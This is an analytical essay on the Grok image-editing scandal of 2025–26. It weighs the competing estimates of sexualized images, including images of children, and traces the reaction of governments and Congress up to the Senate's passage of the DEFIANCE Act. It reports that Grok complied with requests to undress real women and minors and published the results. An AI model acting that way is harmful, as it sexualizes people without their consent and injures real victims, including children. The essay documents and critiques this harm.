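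For *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience analyzed 1,625 of the requests it gathered from a single hour on 7 January, 1,168 about women and 457 about men. It found that 98 percent of those about women were sexualized. But it had collected the requests by searching for keywords, and acknowledged that this biased the selection. A search for abusive terms will mostly return abusive requests, so the 98 percent is not a measure of how people generally used Grok.

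The rate of sexualized images on X had already dropped when the Senate voted. In WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs*, Oh put it at more than 7,700 an hour on 7 January. It was a little over 1,500 after X limited image requests in replies to paying subscribers on 9 January. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a follow-up to Bouchaud's work, found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January.

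### The totals of 22 January

Both estimates in the millions came out on 22 January, nine days after the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, so they cannot have influenced the vote. Before then, news reports had given figures of thousands of images an hour and the proportion of Grok's pictures that showed people in very little clothing, but nobody had published a total.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives the New York Times estimate. The reporters took the number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The surge began on the day Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The reporters then ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find pictures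 containing women and the other to judge whether the pictures were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated, conservatively in their view, that at least 41 percent of the images Grok posted, or 1.8 million, most likely showed women in a sexualized way.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images, based on a random sample of 20,000 images Grok had posted publicly between 29 December and 8 January. CCDH started on 29 December because it treated that as the launch date of the editing feature, according to the Scottish political magazine Holyrood, although some X users had the button by Christmas. CCDH's definition, quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, covered photorealistic images that showed a person in a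 sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear "or similarly revealing clothing", or sexual fluids.

CCDH found 12,995 such images in its sample, 101 of them of people who were probably children, according to a table of its results in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It divided each number by 20,000 and multiplied the result by the total number of images, which it gave as 4.6 million. Working backwards from its published estimates, the unrounded total must have been about 4,621,335:

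- All sexualized images: 12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 64.975 percent, and 64.975 percent of 4,621,335 is 3,002,712.
- Sexualized images of children: 101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.505 percent, and 0.505 percent of 4,621,335 is 23,338.

A different random sample would have given slightly different numbers. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* images is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For all sexualized images, this is about 0.66 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 images either way on a total of 3 million. For images of children, it is about 0.1 points, or 4,500 images. That is about a fifth of the estimated 23,338 and gives a range from about 18,800 to 27,900.

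This margin covers only sampling error, and mistakes in classifying the images could matter much more. CCDH classified them with an AI tool, which it reported had an F1 score of 95 percent. The score combines two kinds of mistake, flagging images that are not sexualized and missing images that are. The true total would be about 2.7 million if the tool made only the first kind and about 3.3 million if it made only the second. It probably made both and they partly cancelled out, but the possible error is still around ten times the sampling error. A CCDH spokesperson described the sample as "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, which would reduce the problem if people checked all 20,000 images and not just the ones the tool had flagged.

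Any error in the total of 4.6 million would also change the estimate in proportion. The Times figures support that total. CCDH's period starts two days before the newspaper's and is otherwise the same. Those two days fall within the stretch when Tweet Binder counted 311,762 images, so one would expect CCDH's total to be slightly above the Times's 4.4 million. However, the two totals may come from similar data and so share any flaw in it.

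Oh's numbers fit less well. Oh's figure of 6,700 sexualized images an hour, or 85 percent of Grok's output, implies that Grok posted about 190,000 images of all kinds a day, while the Times total averages 490,000. With a total as low as Oh's, CCDH's method would have given an estimate of about 1.4 million sexualized images instead of 3 million. Perhaps Oh's collection missed many of Grok's nonsexualized images, which would explain both the lower total and the higher percentage. The counts of sexualized images alone differ less, as the table shows. Its last column converts each count to a daily rate, assuming the period was typical.

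| Count | Published | Period | What it measured | Rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 2 January | Ten minutes on 2 January | Requests for bikini edits | 14,700 |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 7 January | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 161,000 |
| Peryton, in The Guardian | 11 January | 2 January | Requests | 199,612 |
| Conger and colleagues | 22 January | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of women | 200,000 |
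| CCDH | 22 January | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of anyone | 273,000 |

The Times and CCDH estimates differ mostly because they used different definitions. The Times counted only women, while CCDH included men and children. If 81 percent of CCDH's sexualized images showed women, as in Bouchaud's sample, its 65 percent would fall to about 53 percent. The Times's stricter test probably explains the remaining difference between that figure and its own 41 percent. CCDH has a stake in the subject because it campaigns against platforms like X, and Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech there. A court dismissed the case, which was under appeal in January 2026. But CCDH's percentage is broadly in line with Bouchaud's 53 percent, which covered only clothing and left out sexual poses. The two totals suggest that Grok posted between 2 and 3 million sexualized images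 on X in about a week and a half, most of them of women.

### Images of children

AI Forensics found fewer sexualized images of children than CCDH did. CCDH found that such images made up 0.5 percent of the images it analyzed. AI Forensics reported a higher figure, 2 percent, because it counted all images of people who looked 18 or younger, whether or not they were sexualized.

The 2 percent covers young people in any clothing, including fully dressed children. Bouchaud reviewed these roughly 400 images and identified 30 of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. That is 0.15 percent of the sample, less than a third of CCDH's share. Chan gave both numbers in one sentence on 6 January, and a hurried reader could easily have thought that everyone in the 2 percent was undressed. AI Forensics later added a footnote that these people were "not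 necessarily in minimal attire". Applying the 2 percent to 4.6 million images would give more than 92,000 sexualized images of children, a number that neither study supports.

Chance cannot explain the difference between 30 and 101 in two samples of the same size. The definitions probably explain some of it, since CCDH also counted images showing sexual poses or fluids, whatever the child was wearing. The samples also cover different periods. Bouchaud's ended on 1 January, while most of CCDH's images came from the following week, when many more people were using Grok and may have been asking for worse images.

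Both studies also had to rely on appearance to judge age, which is unreliable for older teenagers, especially in a picture that an image model has altered. Bouchaud's category included people who looked 18, the age of legal adulthood, while CCDH described its category as "likely children". Classifying a few dozen older teenagers differently would change either result considerably. Other images clearly showed children. Bouchaud found images of children who looked younger than five, and CCDH found one that turned a child's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini.

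CCDH also found that 29 of the 101 images were still publicly accessible in posts on X on 15 January, according to Holyrood. Even after X removed a post, people could still open the image at its direct web address, Engadget reported.

### Grok's website and app

These counts cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. People could also make images and videos with Grok Imagine on Grok's own website and app, where the results stayed private unless the user shared a link. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X*, published on 7 January, drew on about 1,200 such links archived since August 2025. Bouchaud reviewed them and found that around 800 still contained an image or video. The material included full nudity, sexual acts involving real celebrities, and sexual violence. Bouchaud judged that almost 10 percent of the items showed photorealistic, very young-looking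 people in sexual activity.

That 10 percent cannot be applied to Grok Imagine as a whole, because the collection contained only links that someone had shared and an archive had saved, and people probably share extreme material more often than dull material. AI Forensics later analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, but it did not present them as a representative sample either. Grok's site and app could produce material far more explicit than its account on X could, and some people used them for this. There is no comparable estimate of how much they made, so the total for all of Grok's products must be higher than the X figures by an unknown amount.

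### Real people, consent and the law

The totals count sexualized images, not abused people or altered photographs. As Engadget noted, CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its 3 million includes images of fictional people generated from written descriptions as well as altered photographs of real people. The Times also classified the images by what they showed. Its reporters found influencers, musicians, actresses and apparently ordinary users among the women, but did not estimate how many of the 1.8 million images showed real people.

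CCDH did not say how many of the images were made without the consent of the person shown, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, nevertheless gives "around 3 million non-consensual sexualized images" as though CCDH had established it. The headline of MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) similarly goes beyond what CCDH reported, because a picture of an invented person is not a deepfake in the usual sense.

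Still, there is good reason to think consent was often missing. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 95 percent were replies. In 97.5 percent of those replies, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover all uses of Grok, including requests to check facts, and at least about a quarter of the posts asked for an image. Some women may also have invited the edits, and some users may have replied with photographs of themselves. Fontana and colleagues, who used a narrower definition and found such images in about 3 percent of Grok's image conversations in February and March 2026, could read the requests but still had to infer consent from whether users wrote about themselves or someone else.

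The number of images is also a poor guide to the number of victims, because one person could be the subject of many images. Bouchaud found five requests from other users under a single post by a teenager, ranging from a degrading costume to an explicit sexual pose, and Grok carried out all of them. A woman who complained in public could attract many more requests. Public figures made up only about 6 percent of the images in Bouchaud's sample, so most of the people shown, if they were real, were probably private individuals or little-known influencers.

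No one has sorted the images by whether they met a legal definition. CCDH's category includes images of people in swimwear and underwear, most of which fall outside the federal definition of an intimate image. CCDH also did not check each of the 23,338 images of children against the law on CSAM. Some of the images would clearly have qualified as intimate, but the published data are not enough to estimate how many did, or how many were CSAM.

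## The public and political reaction before the Senate acted

Women were complaining on X about Grok's edits before anyone had tried to count them, and complaints about the new edit button had begun by 24 December. On 28 December, Grok posted a picture of two girls in sexualized clothing. It later generated an apology that put the girls' ages at 12 to 16 and attributed the image to "a failure in safeguards". In another post, quoted in The Nightly's *Elon Musk's purported ex, Ashley St Clair, accuses Grok*, Grok called an image that had upset people "just pixels" and suggested that they log off. Neither text shows what xAI thought, but reporters had little else to quote because xAI was sending them only its automated reply.

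### The first reports and women's accounts

Julie Yukari, a 31-year-old musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself with her cat just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw notifications that users were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She told Reuters she had assumed it would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X. When she protested on the site, other users asked Grok for more explicit pictures. She described feeling "shame for a body that is not even mine".

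Reuters published her account on 2 January, along with its count of requests over ten minutes. It also spoke to people who felt xAI had ignored them. Tyler Johnston, director of the AI watchdog group The Midas Project, said the group had signed a letter the previous August warning that xAI's image generator was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized". Dani Pinter, a lawyer at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, called the outcome "entirely predictable and avoidable". Her organization then asked the federal government to investigate, according to The Dallas Express.

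*Elon Musk ex Ashley St. Clair says she's considering legal action* (Nolan, 2026) quotes two journalists who found similar pictures of themselves. Samantha Smith said she felt "dehumanized". Charlie Smith, who works in Britain, wrote that what might seem "a bit of fun" had left her feeling violated.

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, began posting about the images on Sunday 4 January, after a friend alerted her to them. The next day she told Nolan, of Fortune, that one picture showed her almost naked with her toddler's backpack in the background. According to The American Bazaar, she also told NBC News that users had Grok undress a photograph of her at 14. St. Clair was already at odds with Musk, who had questioned whether he was the father, but her account has outside support because Fortune reviewed several of the images, including fakes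 of her.

St. Clair said that other women had contacted her with similar experiences and that the abuse was pushing women out of public debate. She also said that after she complained, X cancelled the Premium membership that had let her earn money from her posts. The only explanation Gizmodo found was in another text generated by Grok, which listed her "public accusations" among the likely reasons.

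### Governments outside the United States

France acted on the day the Reuters count came out. Three ministers reported "manifestly illegal" content to prosecutors and sought its quick removal through Pharos, the state's service for reporting illegal material online. Digital Policy Alert's *Government announced investigation into X over Grok-generated sexist and sexual content* (2026) reports that they also asked the media regulator, Arcom, to check whether X had broken the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to reduce the risk of spreading illegal content. Two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel, also filed complaints. The Paris prosecutor's office added the reports to an existing investigation of X. The maximum penalty for the offence is two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to Security Affairs' *French authorities investigate AI 'undressing'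 deepfakes on X*.

Also on 2 January, India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to remove unlawful content, act against the users responsible and review how Grok was built and governed. If it did not comply, X risked losing its legal protection from liability for users' posts. Chan reported that the deadline passed without public comment from the government. On 5 January Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, rejected the "spicy" label for Grok's adult setting, saying, "This is not spicy. This is illegal."

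In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and reports CSAM, then said it had found criminal imagery of girls aged 11 to 13 made with Grok, Island FM reported. On 7 January a House of Commons committee on women and equality stopped posting on X. Prime Minister Keir Starmer told a radio station on 8 January that the images were "disgraceful" and that he had asked for "all options to be on the table", as Luck reported in *'Disgraceful' Prime Minister slams Grok over sexualised AI images*. On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images in replies. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it an insult that people could still make such images if they paid.

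Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. Both governments restricted Grok rather than the whole of X, and Fortune (2026) described them as the first in the world to take action against the chatbot. Malaysia's regulator imposed its block after sending notices to X and xAI and finding their replies inadequate.

On 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation of X. It was examining whether the company had assessed the risks to British users before making significant changes to its service, a question that bears directly on the release of the edit button. It was also examining whether X had taken appropriate steps to keep users from seeing illegal images, removed those images quickly once it knew of them, and kept children away from pornography. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

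Kendall announced that afternoon that it would become an offence within the week to create or request an intimate image without consent. Parliament had passed the law the year before, but the government had not yet brought it into force. She also promised to ban companies from supplying nudification tools. *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons* (Kendall, 2026) describes the existing British offence of sharing intimate deepfakes as covering images of "people in their underwear". The British government could therefore call many of the pictures illegal, though a US prosecutor probably could not.

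### Members of Congress

American politicians in both parties condemned the images, but Democrats did so more often and were much more willing to blame Musk. *X's deepfake machine is infuriating policymakers around the globe* (Feiner, 2026), last updated on 8 January, is the fullest record of their statements.

Several members of Congress wanted the government to enforce the Take It Down Act. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said that Attorney General Pam Bondi had to choose between "the President's Big Tech friends" and young Americans. Representative Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat who co-led the House version of the act, asked Bondi and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Grok and xAI immediately. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, the act's lead Democratic sponsor in the Senate, warned X that the law would "soon require" it to change.

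Dean's Republican partner on the House bill, María Elvira Salazar of Florida, called the images "disgusting, wrong, and illegal" and wanted X to take them all down immediately rather than wait for the removal rules to take effect in May. She overstated her own act, saying it was "crystal clear" and banned making such images as well as sharing them. In CyberScoop's *Elon Musk is playing with fire*, lawyers and congressional staff expected the law to be harder to apply to anything milder than nudes and sexualized pictures of minors.

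A spokesperson for Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had sponsored the act with Klobuchar, at first declined to comment to Feiner. By about 9 January, Cruz had posted on X that "these unlawful images" should come down and that "guardrails should be put in place", while praising the company for addressing the problem. Users responded by having Grok make pictures of Cruz, some showing him naked or in a dress, according to The Blaze's *Ted Cruz pelted with insane AI memes* (2026).

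Other members of Congress called for new laws or action by the states. Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, promoted his Deepfake Liability Act, which he said would make hosting sexualized deepfakes "a board-level problem" for Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who co-wrote Section 230, said the law did not protect what a company's own chatbot generated. He told Axios that he wanted states to hold X and Musk accountable if the Justice Department would not (*Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags*, 2026).

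Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also told the company to tighten its guardrails immediately. But she presented the episode as a reason to pass her federal AI framework, which would write into law President Trump's executive order meant to stop states from enforcing their AI rules. By contrast, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained that the White House was trying to stop states from regulating AI while Grok was "churning out" sexualized images.

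None of these members mentioned the DEFIANCE Act in the statements that Feiner and Axios published. During the first week of January, members of Congress mainly discussed enforcement, the Take It Down Act and the liability of companies, and said little about giving victims a right to sue the people who made the images.

On 9 January, Wyden and two other Democratic senators, Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, asked the chief executives of Apple and Google in a letter to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk dealt with the images. The senators argued that the stores' own rules banned such content. They also warned that if Apple and Google ignored X, they would undermine their claims "in public and in court" that an app store is safer than downloading software directly, an argument both companies use to defend their control over apps.

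The announcement from the Office of Senator Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, noted that after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, Apple and Google had quickly removed apps that people used to lawfully report immigration enforcement. Those removals show that the companies could act fast when they chose to, though removing a major social network would have affected far more people. The X and Grok apps were still available on 15 January, when campaigners repeated the demand.

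A second letter, dated 13 January, went to X, Alphabet, Meta, Reddit, Snap and TikTok. Eight Democratic senators signed it, including Luján, Blumenthal, Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware and Adam Schiff of California. They requested documents on how the companies defined and policed deepfakes, governed AI tools that could make suggestive content, and blocked such images, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). They also asked about "bikini" and "non-nude" pictures, which federal law mostly doesn't cover. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester cited reports that Grok was making about one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute. Oh's count from the week before works out to more than 110 sexualized images a minute, with or without consent. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on the same day the letter was dated, and the public record doesn't show which came first.

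No Republican signed either letter. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, later told NOTUS that she had invited every Republican on the committee to join a third letter, addressed to Musk, and that none did. She suspected that they saw criticism of Musk as criticism of Trump. Some may have objected to the wording or preferred to act alone, as Cruz and Salazar had. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, gave a legal reason in the same article, saying he knew of no federal law that xAI was breaking.

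The Trump administration said little in public. A Justice Department spokesperson promised to "aggressively prosecute any producer or possessor of CSAM", but the published statement did not address images of adults. The Federal Trade Commission declined to comment to Reuters and did not respond to Axios or Feiner. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said Vice President JD Vance had called the images "entirely unacceptable" in a private meeting. Vance had not commented publicly when Sky News published *JD Vance agrees sexualised AI deepfakes 'entirely unacceptable,' Lammy says* (2026).

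### The defence offered by X and Musk

Musk at first treated the trend as a joke, posting laugh-cry emojis on 2 January in response to bikini edits of famous people, including himself. By the next day he had warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", and X's Safety account had repeated the warning.

There is a reasonable argument for punishing users who break the law. Grok does not make images spontaneously, as Musk pointed out in a later post quoted in People Daily's *Elon Musk's baby mama sues over explicit images generated by Grok*. The user chooses the photograph, writes the request and can usually tell better than Grok whether the person pictured agreed. This approach also leaves everyone else free to edit their own photographs. The Take It Down Act's criminal penalties follow similar reasoning.

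Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that xAI was "creating this new material" and that both the company and the user could be liable for the same image. Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford policy fellow, was more cautious when she spoke to Nolan. No court had yet decided whether a chatbot's output counts as the platform's own speech, which Section 230 would not protect. Only xAI could change which images Grok would generate, regardless of how courts ruled on liability.

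X also promised to remove illegal material and suspend the accounts responsible, and some of the images of minors disappeared. Malaysia's regulator found this insufficient after reading what X sent it on 7 and 9 January. In a statement quoted by Marketing-Interactive (2026), the regulator said X had relied on reports from users and had "failed to address the inherent risks posed by the design and operation" of Grok.

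Musk's third argument was that the British government "wants any excuse for censorship". He wrote this on the weekend of 10 and 11 January and also called the government "fascist", Newswav reported. Allies of Trump also criticized Starmer's government, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, called for sanctions on Britain if it banned X.

The fear of a ban had some basis, since ministers had said they would support Ofcom if it sought a court order to block X. By Kendall's figures, X had 19 million British users, more than a quarter of whom relied on it as their main source of news. Blocking it would silence much lawful speech to stop one feature, and Ofcom acknowledged that such an order would be a significant step because it would affect access to information. French prosecutors and the European Commission had been examining X over other matters before the images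 appeared, so Musk could plausibly say that European officials were already hostile to the company.

Ofcom replied that it was "not a censor". It judges whether a platform has adequate systems and does not order the removal of particular posts. British law does not require X to restrict what people see in other countries, and a court could block the site only if that was proportionate and necessary to prevent significant harm. Kendall told Parliament that the issue was violence against women and girls, not freedom of speech. Later in January, DiResta and Szóka (2026) argued in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* that the language of free speech was obscuring responsibility for real harm.

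By the morning of 13 January, Britain had opened an investigation, France had referred images to prosecutors, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot but left X available. Musk's charge would have been stronger if governments had used the images to suppress criticism or shut down X. Some objections also came from politicians who did not want to restrict X. Cruz praised the company in the same post in which he asked it to take the images down.

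## How the Senate passed the bill and why the House has not voted

On 13 January 2026, Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the DEFIANCE Act, which had been in the Judiciary Committee for almost eight months. No senator objected, so the bill passed and went to the House of Representatives. The Senate had passed an earlier version the same way in July 2024, a month before Grok could generate images, but the House let that version lapse.

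### How unanimous consent works

A bill normally reaches a vote in the Senate after a committee examines it and party leaders schedule a debate, which opponents can prolong unless 60 senators vote to end it. The Senate can skip these stages by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to set aside its usual rules, and the presiding officer grants the request if nobody objects.

The Congressional Record's *Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2024* (2024) shows how this worked on 23 July 2024. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the Senate to discharge the Judiciary Committee, which means taking the bill from it before it has finished, and to consider the bill immediately. After a clerk read the title, Schumer asked the Senate to replace the text with a new version by Durbin and Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and to treat the bill as having had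 its third reading, a formality before final passage. The presiding officer asked if anyone wanted to debate the bill and, when nobody did, declared it passed. Schumer then disposed of the motion to reconsider, so that no senator could reopen the decision later.

The Senate did not call the roll, so there is no list of who supported the bill and no count of the senators present, though there may have been very few. Two days later, a senator said in the Congressional Record (2024) that the bill had passed "late Tuesday night after most were gone". GovInfo, the government's online archive, lists the discharge at about 7:30 p.m. Washington time.

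"Unanimous" therefore means that no senator objected, not that 100 senators voted yes. The lack of an objection is still some evidence of support, because party leaders usually tell every senator's office about a request for unanimous consent beforehand, and a senator who can't attend can ask a colleague to object. But a senator might stay silent out of indifference, or to avoid being the one who blocked help for victims of sexual deepfakes.

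Most members of Congress have never had to explain their position on the bill. On 2 December 2026, Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a web page that sorts members by their own public statements, listed eight supporters across both chambers, no opponents, and 525 members with no position on record. The list is incomplete, since it includes no independents among the supporters even though Angus King of Maine, an independent, was an original cosponsor. Even so, eight is a small number for a bill that news reports regularly describe as having passed unanimously.

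### Lummis's objection and the first passage

Durbin introduced the first version of the DEFIANCE Act, S. 3696, on 30 January 2024, after sexually explicit deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X late that month.

He first asked for unanimous consent on 12 June 2024. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected, and one objection was enough to stop the bill that day. According to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024), she said she strongly supported the bill's intent but thought it was "overly broad in scope". She feared that platforms would be liable for deepfakes they did not know they were hosting and would have to police users' posts constantly. Even platforms that tried in good faith to remove illegal images, she said, could face many frivolous lawsuits. She preferred a bill by Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the future Take It Down Act, which she said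 focused on publishers and people who knowingly distributed the images.

Durbin replied that there was "no liability under this proposed law for tech platforms". He also pointed out that victims could sue only people who knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the person shown had not consented.

Lummis soon cosponsored another bill against sexual deepfakes, according to The Daily Dot. It had also reported that she received financial backing from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in an AI platform that profited from nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. That backing doesn't prove why she objected. She gave the usual reasons of Section 230's defenders and named a bill she would accept instead.

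Six weeks later Schumer made the request that succeeded, and Lummis did not object. Both requests included a substitute text by Durbin and Grassley. The transcripts don't show whether the two senators had changed the text between the requests to satisfy Lummis, or whether she had decided not to fight the bill again.

In the House, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat who has found sexual deepfakes of herself online, had introduced a matching bill with four Republican and four Democratic cosponsors. The House voted on neither version, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In *Durbin Successfully Passes Bill To Combat Nonconsensual, Sexually-Explicit Deepfake Images*, Dick Durbin's office says House Republicans stalled the bill.

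Ocasio-Cortez gave a milder explanation in the Washington Examiner's *Paris Hilton teams up with AOC to push House* (2026). She said the bill had passed "at the end of 2024" and that the Congress had ended just as the bill's supporters were making "real breakthroughs". But the Senate had passed it in July 2024, which left the House more than five months to act, though an election campaign took up part of that time.

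### Reintroduction after the Take It Down Act

On 21 May 2025, two days after President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, the sponsors reintroduced the DEFIANCE Act, as S. 1837 in the Senate and H.R. 3562 in the House. Durbin's main Republican partner was Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, and Ocasio-Cortez's was Laurel Lee of Florida. The other original Senate cosponsors included the conservative Republicans Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike Lee of Utah, and the Democrats Schumer and Peter Welch of Vermont.

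The day before the bill was reintroduced, Axios (2025) reported that advocates expected it to pass easily. Omny Miranda Martone, who runs the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, which helped write the bill, predicted that the Senate would pass it "very quickly" and that the House would follow a few months later. Sponsors and advocates regarded it as a necessary companion to the Take It Down Act. Axios added that Melania Trump, whose backing had been crucial to that law, could help again, but Martone said the first lady was not involved at the time.

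Unlike the Take It Down Act, the DEFIANCE Act had the support of free speech advocates such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. In a letter that Durbin read from in June 2024, the center called the bill "a narrowly-tailored solution" to "a uniquely compelling problem", which is close to the language courts use when deciding whether a law restricting speech is constitutional. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, later praised the bill because it goes after whoever creates or shares a forgery and not the site hosting it, according to Semblen. Anti-violence groups such as RAINN also supported the bill because it would let survivors sue offenders themselves.

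S. 1837 spent 237 days in committee before the Senate passed it, which is a bit surprising given how little opposition it faced. The 2024 version took 175 days, even though one senator openly blocked it at one point.

### The Senate on 13 January 2026

Durbin was the only senator who spoke about the bill. According to the Congressional Record (2026), Graham could not be there, and the next two speakers, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and Mark Warner of Virginia, spoke about health insurance instead.

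Durbin began by talking about children and their phones. He thanked his cosponsors, said the bill would build on the Take It Down Act, and cited a survey in which 85 percent of Republicans and Democrats supported a ban on nonconsensual, sexually explicit deepfakes. He then said that X users could ask Grok "to undress women and underage girls in photos" and that X had not stopped this even after the press reported it. "They don't take the images off the internet," he told the Senate.

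That was too sweeping. X had removed some of the images of children, and four days earlier it had allowed only paying subscribers to request images in replies. The number of sexualized images then fell sharply, but Grok was still making them, as Durbin said.

Durbin's next sentence was more misleading. He said the bill was critical because "if they are guilty of such reckless misconduct, they can be sued". In context, "they" seems to mean X and Grok, yet in June 2024 he had assured Lummis that tech platforms would have no liability. Nine days after the Senate vote, Laurel Lee, the bill's leading Republican in the House, said the bill was "not a cause of action against a tech company". A senator who relied on Durbin's speech might have thought the bill did more about X than its sponsors believed.

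Durbin also said that Ocasio-Cortez's measure was bipartisan "as it passed the House of Representatives". The House had never passed it, and the version of the speech in his office's press release leaves those words out.

Durbin repeated much of what he had said in June 2024. In both speeches he asked senators to imagine losing control over their likeness, quoted Ocasio-Cortez on the shock of seeing such images, and told the story of at least 22 students at an Illinois high school who learned that they appeared in deepfakes. In 2026 he added a mention of the Take It Down Act, two paragraphs on Grok, and figures from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. He said the center had counted 5,000 AI-generated child sexual abuse images in 2023 and more than 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Those figures stop six months before the Grok scandal, so Durbin could have argued that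 the problem was growing quickly without mentioning X.

Durbin then asked the Senate to discharge the committee and take up the bill. The clerk read the title, nobody objected, and Durbin asked the Senate to consider the bill read a third time and passed. Unlike Schumer in 2024, he offered no substitute text, so the Senate passed the bill as he had introduced it in May 2025, with that year still in its name.

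### Whether the Grok images caused the vote

Like Bloomberg Law, other reports linked the vote to the images. Mollenkamp wrote in *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill* that the bill passed "in the wake of an outcry" over Grok. Garcia wrote in *AOC’s bill to ban deepfake AI porn passed the Senate* that the idea of banning such images had "gained massive steam" as they spread on X. The dates fit, since the Senate passed the bill 11 days after Reuters published its count of requests to Grok. Durbin also used Grok as his most recent example.

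These reports show what well-informed people in Washington believed at the time. They are weaker as evidence of why senators acted, because neither Mollenkamp nor Garcia quotes a senator who said Grok had changed their mind or timetable. The Washington Times (2026), by contrast, covered the vote on the same day without mentioning Grok or X. It reported that Durbin hoped the Take It Down Act would give his bill more momentum, and suggested that Melania Trump might lobby for it.

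The Senate had already passed a bill in July 2024 that would have let victims of deepfakes sue, so the Grok images can't explain why it was willing to allow such lawsuits. They can't explain the content of the bill it passed in January 2026 either, because the sponsors had finished the text seven months before X added the edit button and the Senate passed it unchanged. The bill's opening findings mention a photograph altered "to digitally remove the clothing" of the person shown, which describes the output of any nudification tool, including Grok. The findings also refer to "hundreds of apps" and not to a social network with its own image generator. A bill written in response to Grok would probably have dealt directly with a company whose chatbot both makes the images and publishes them.

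The Take It Down Act may better explain why nobody objected. In 2024 Lummis had complained that Congress should start with that narrower law, and it had since done so. The law gave victims no civil claim of their own, so Durbin could present his bill as completing what Congress had already approved. But by January 2026 the Take It Down Act had been law for almost eight months, so it doesn't explain why Durbin made his request in the second week of January rather than months earlier.

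The Grok images are the best available explanation for why the Senate passed the bill in January. Durbin could ask for unanimous consent whenever he thought no colleague would object, without a committee vote or days of debate. By then he had a current example that most senators would have seen in the news. The images also made objecting more embarrassing, though there is no sign that anyone wanted to object.

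The DEFIANCE Act was also convenient for senators, who could pass it without taking a position on Musk. It already had Graham, Hawley and Mike Lee as sponsors, while enforcement and company liability had divided members of Congress in the first week of January.

Nobody has published an account of when Durbin decided to make his request, so he may have planned it before Christmas. The earlier bill had passed within six months, and advocates had expected this one to pass quickly, so a vote in early 2026 would not have been strange even without the scandal. I would change my reading if a Senate aide's emails showed that the date had already been set in December.

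The likeliest account is that the Grok images brought forward a vote that the Senate would have taken sooner or later.

### Why the same images produced no vote in the House

House members saw the same images as senators and had a companion bill ready. From 22 January they also had the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million sexualized images. The House still did not pass the bill that winter, which suggests that public anger was not enough.

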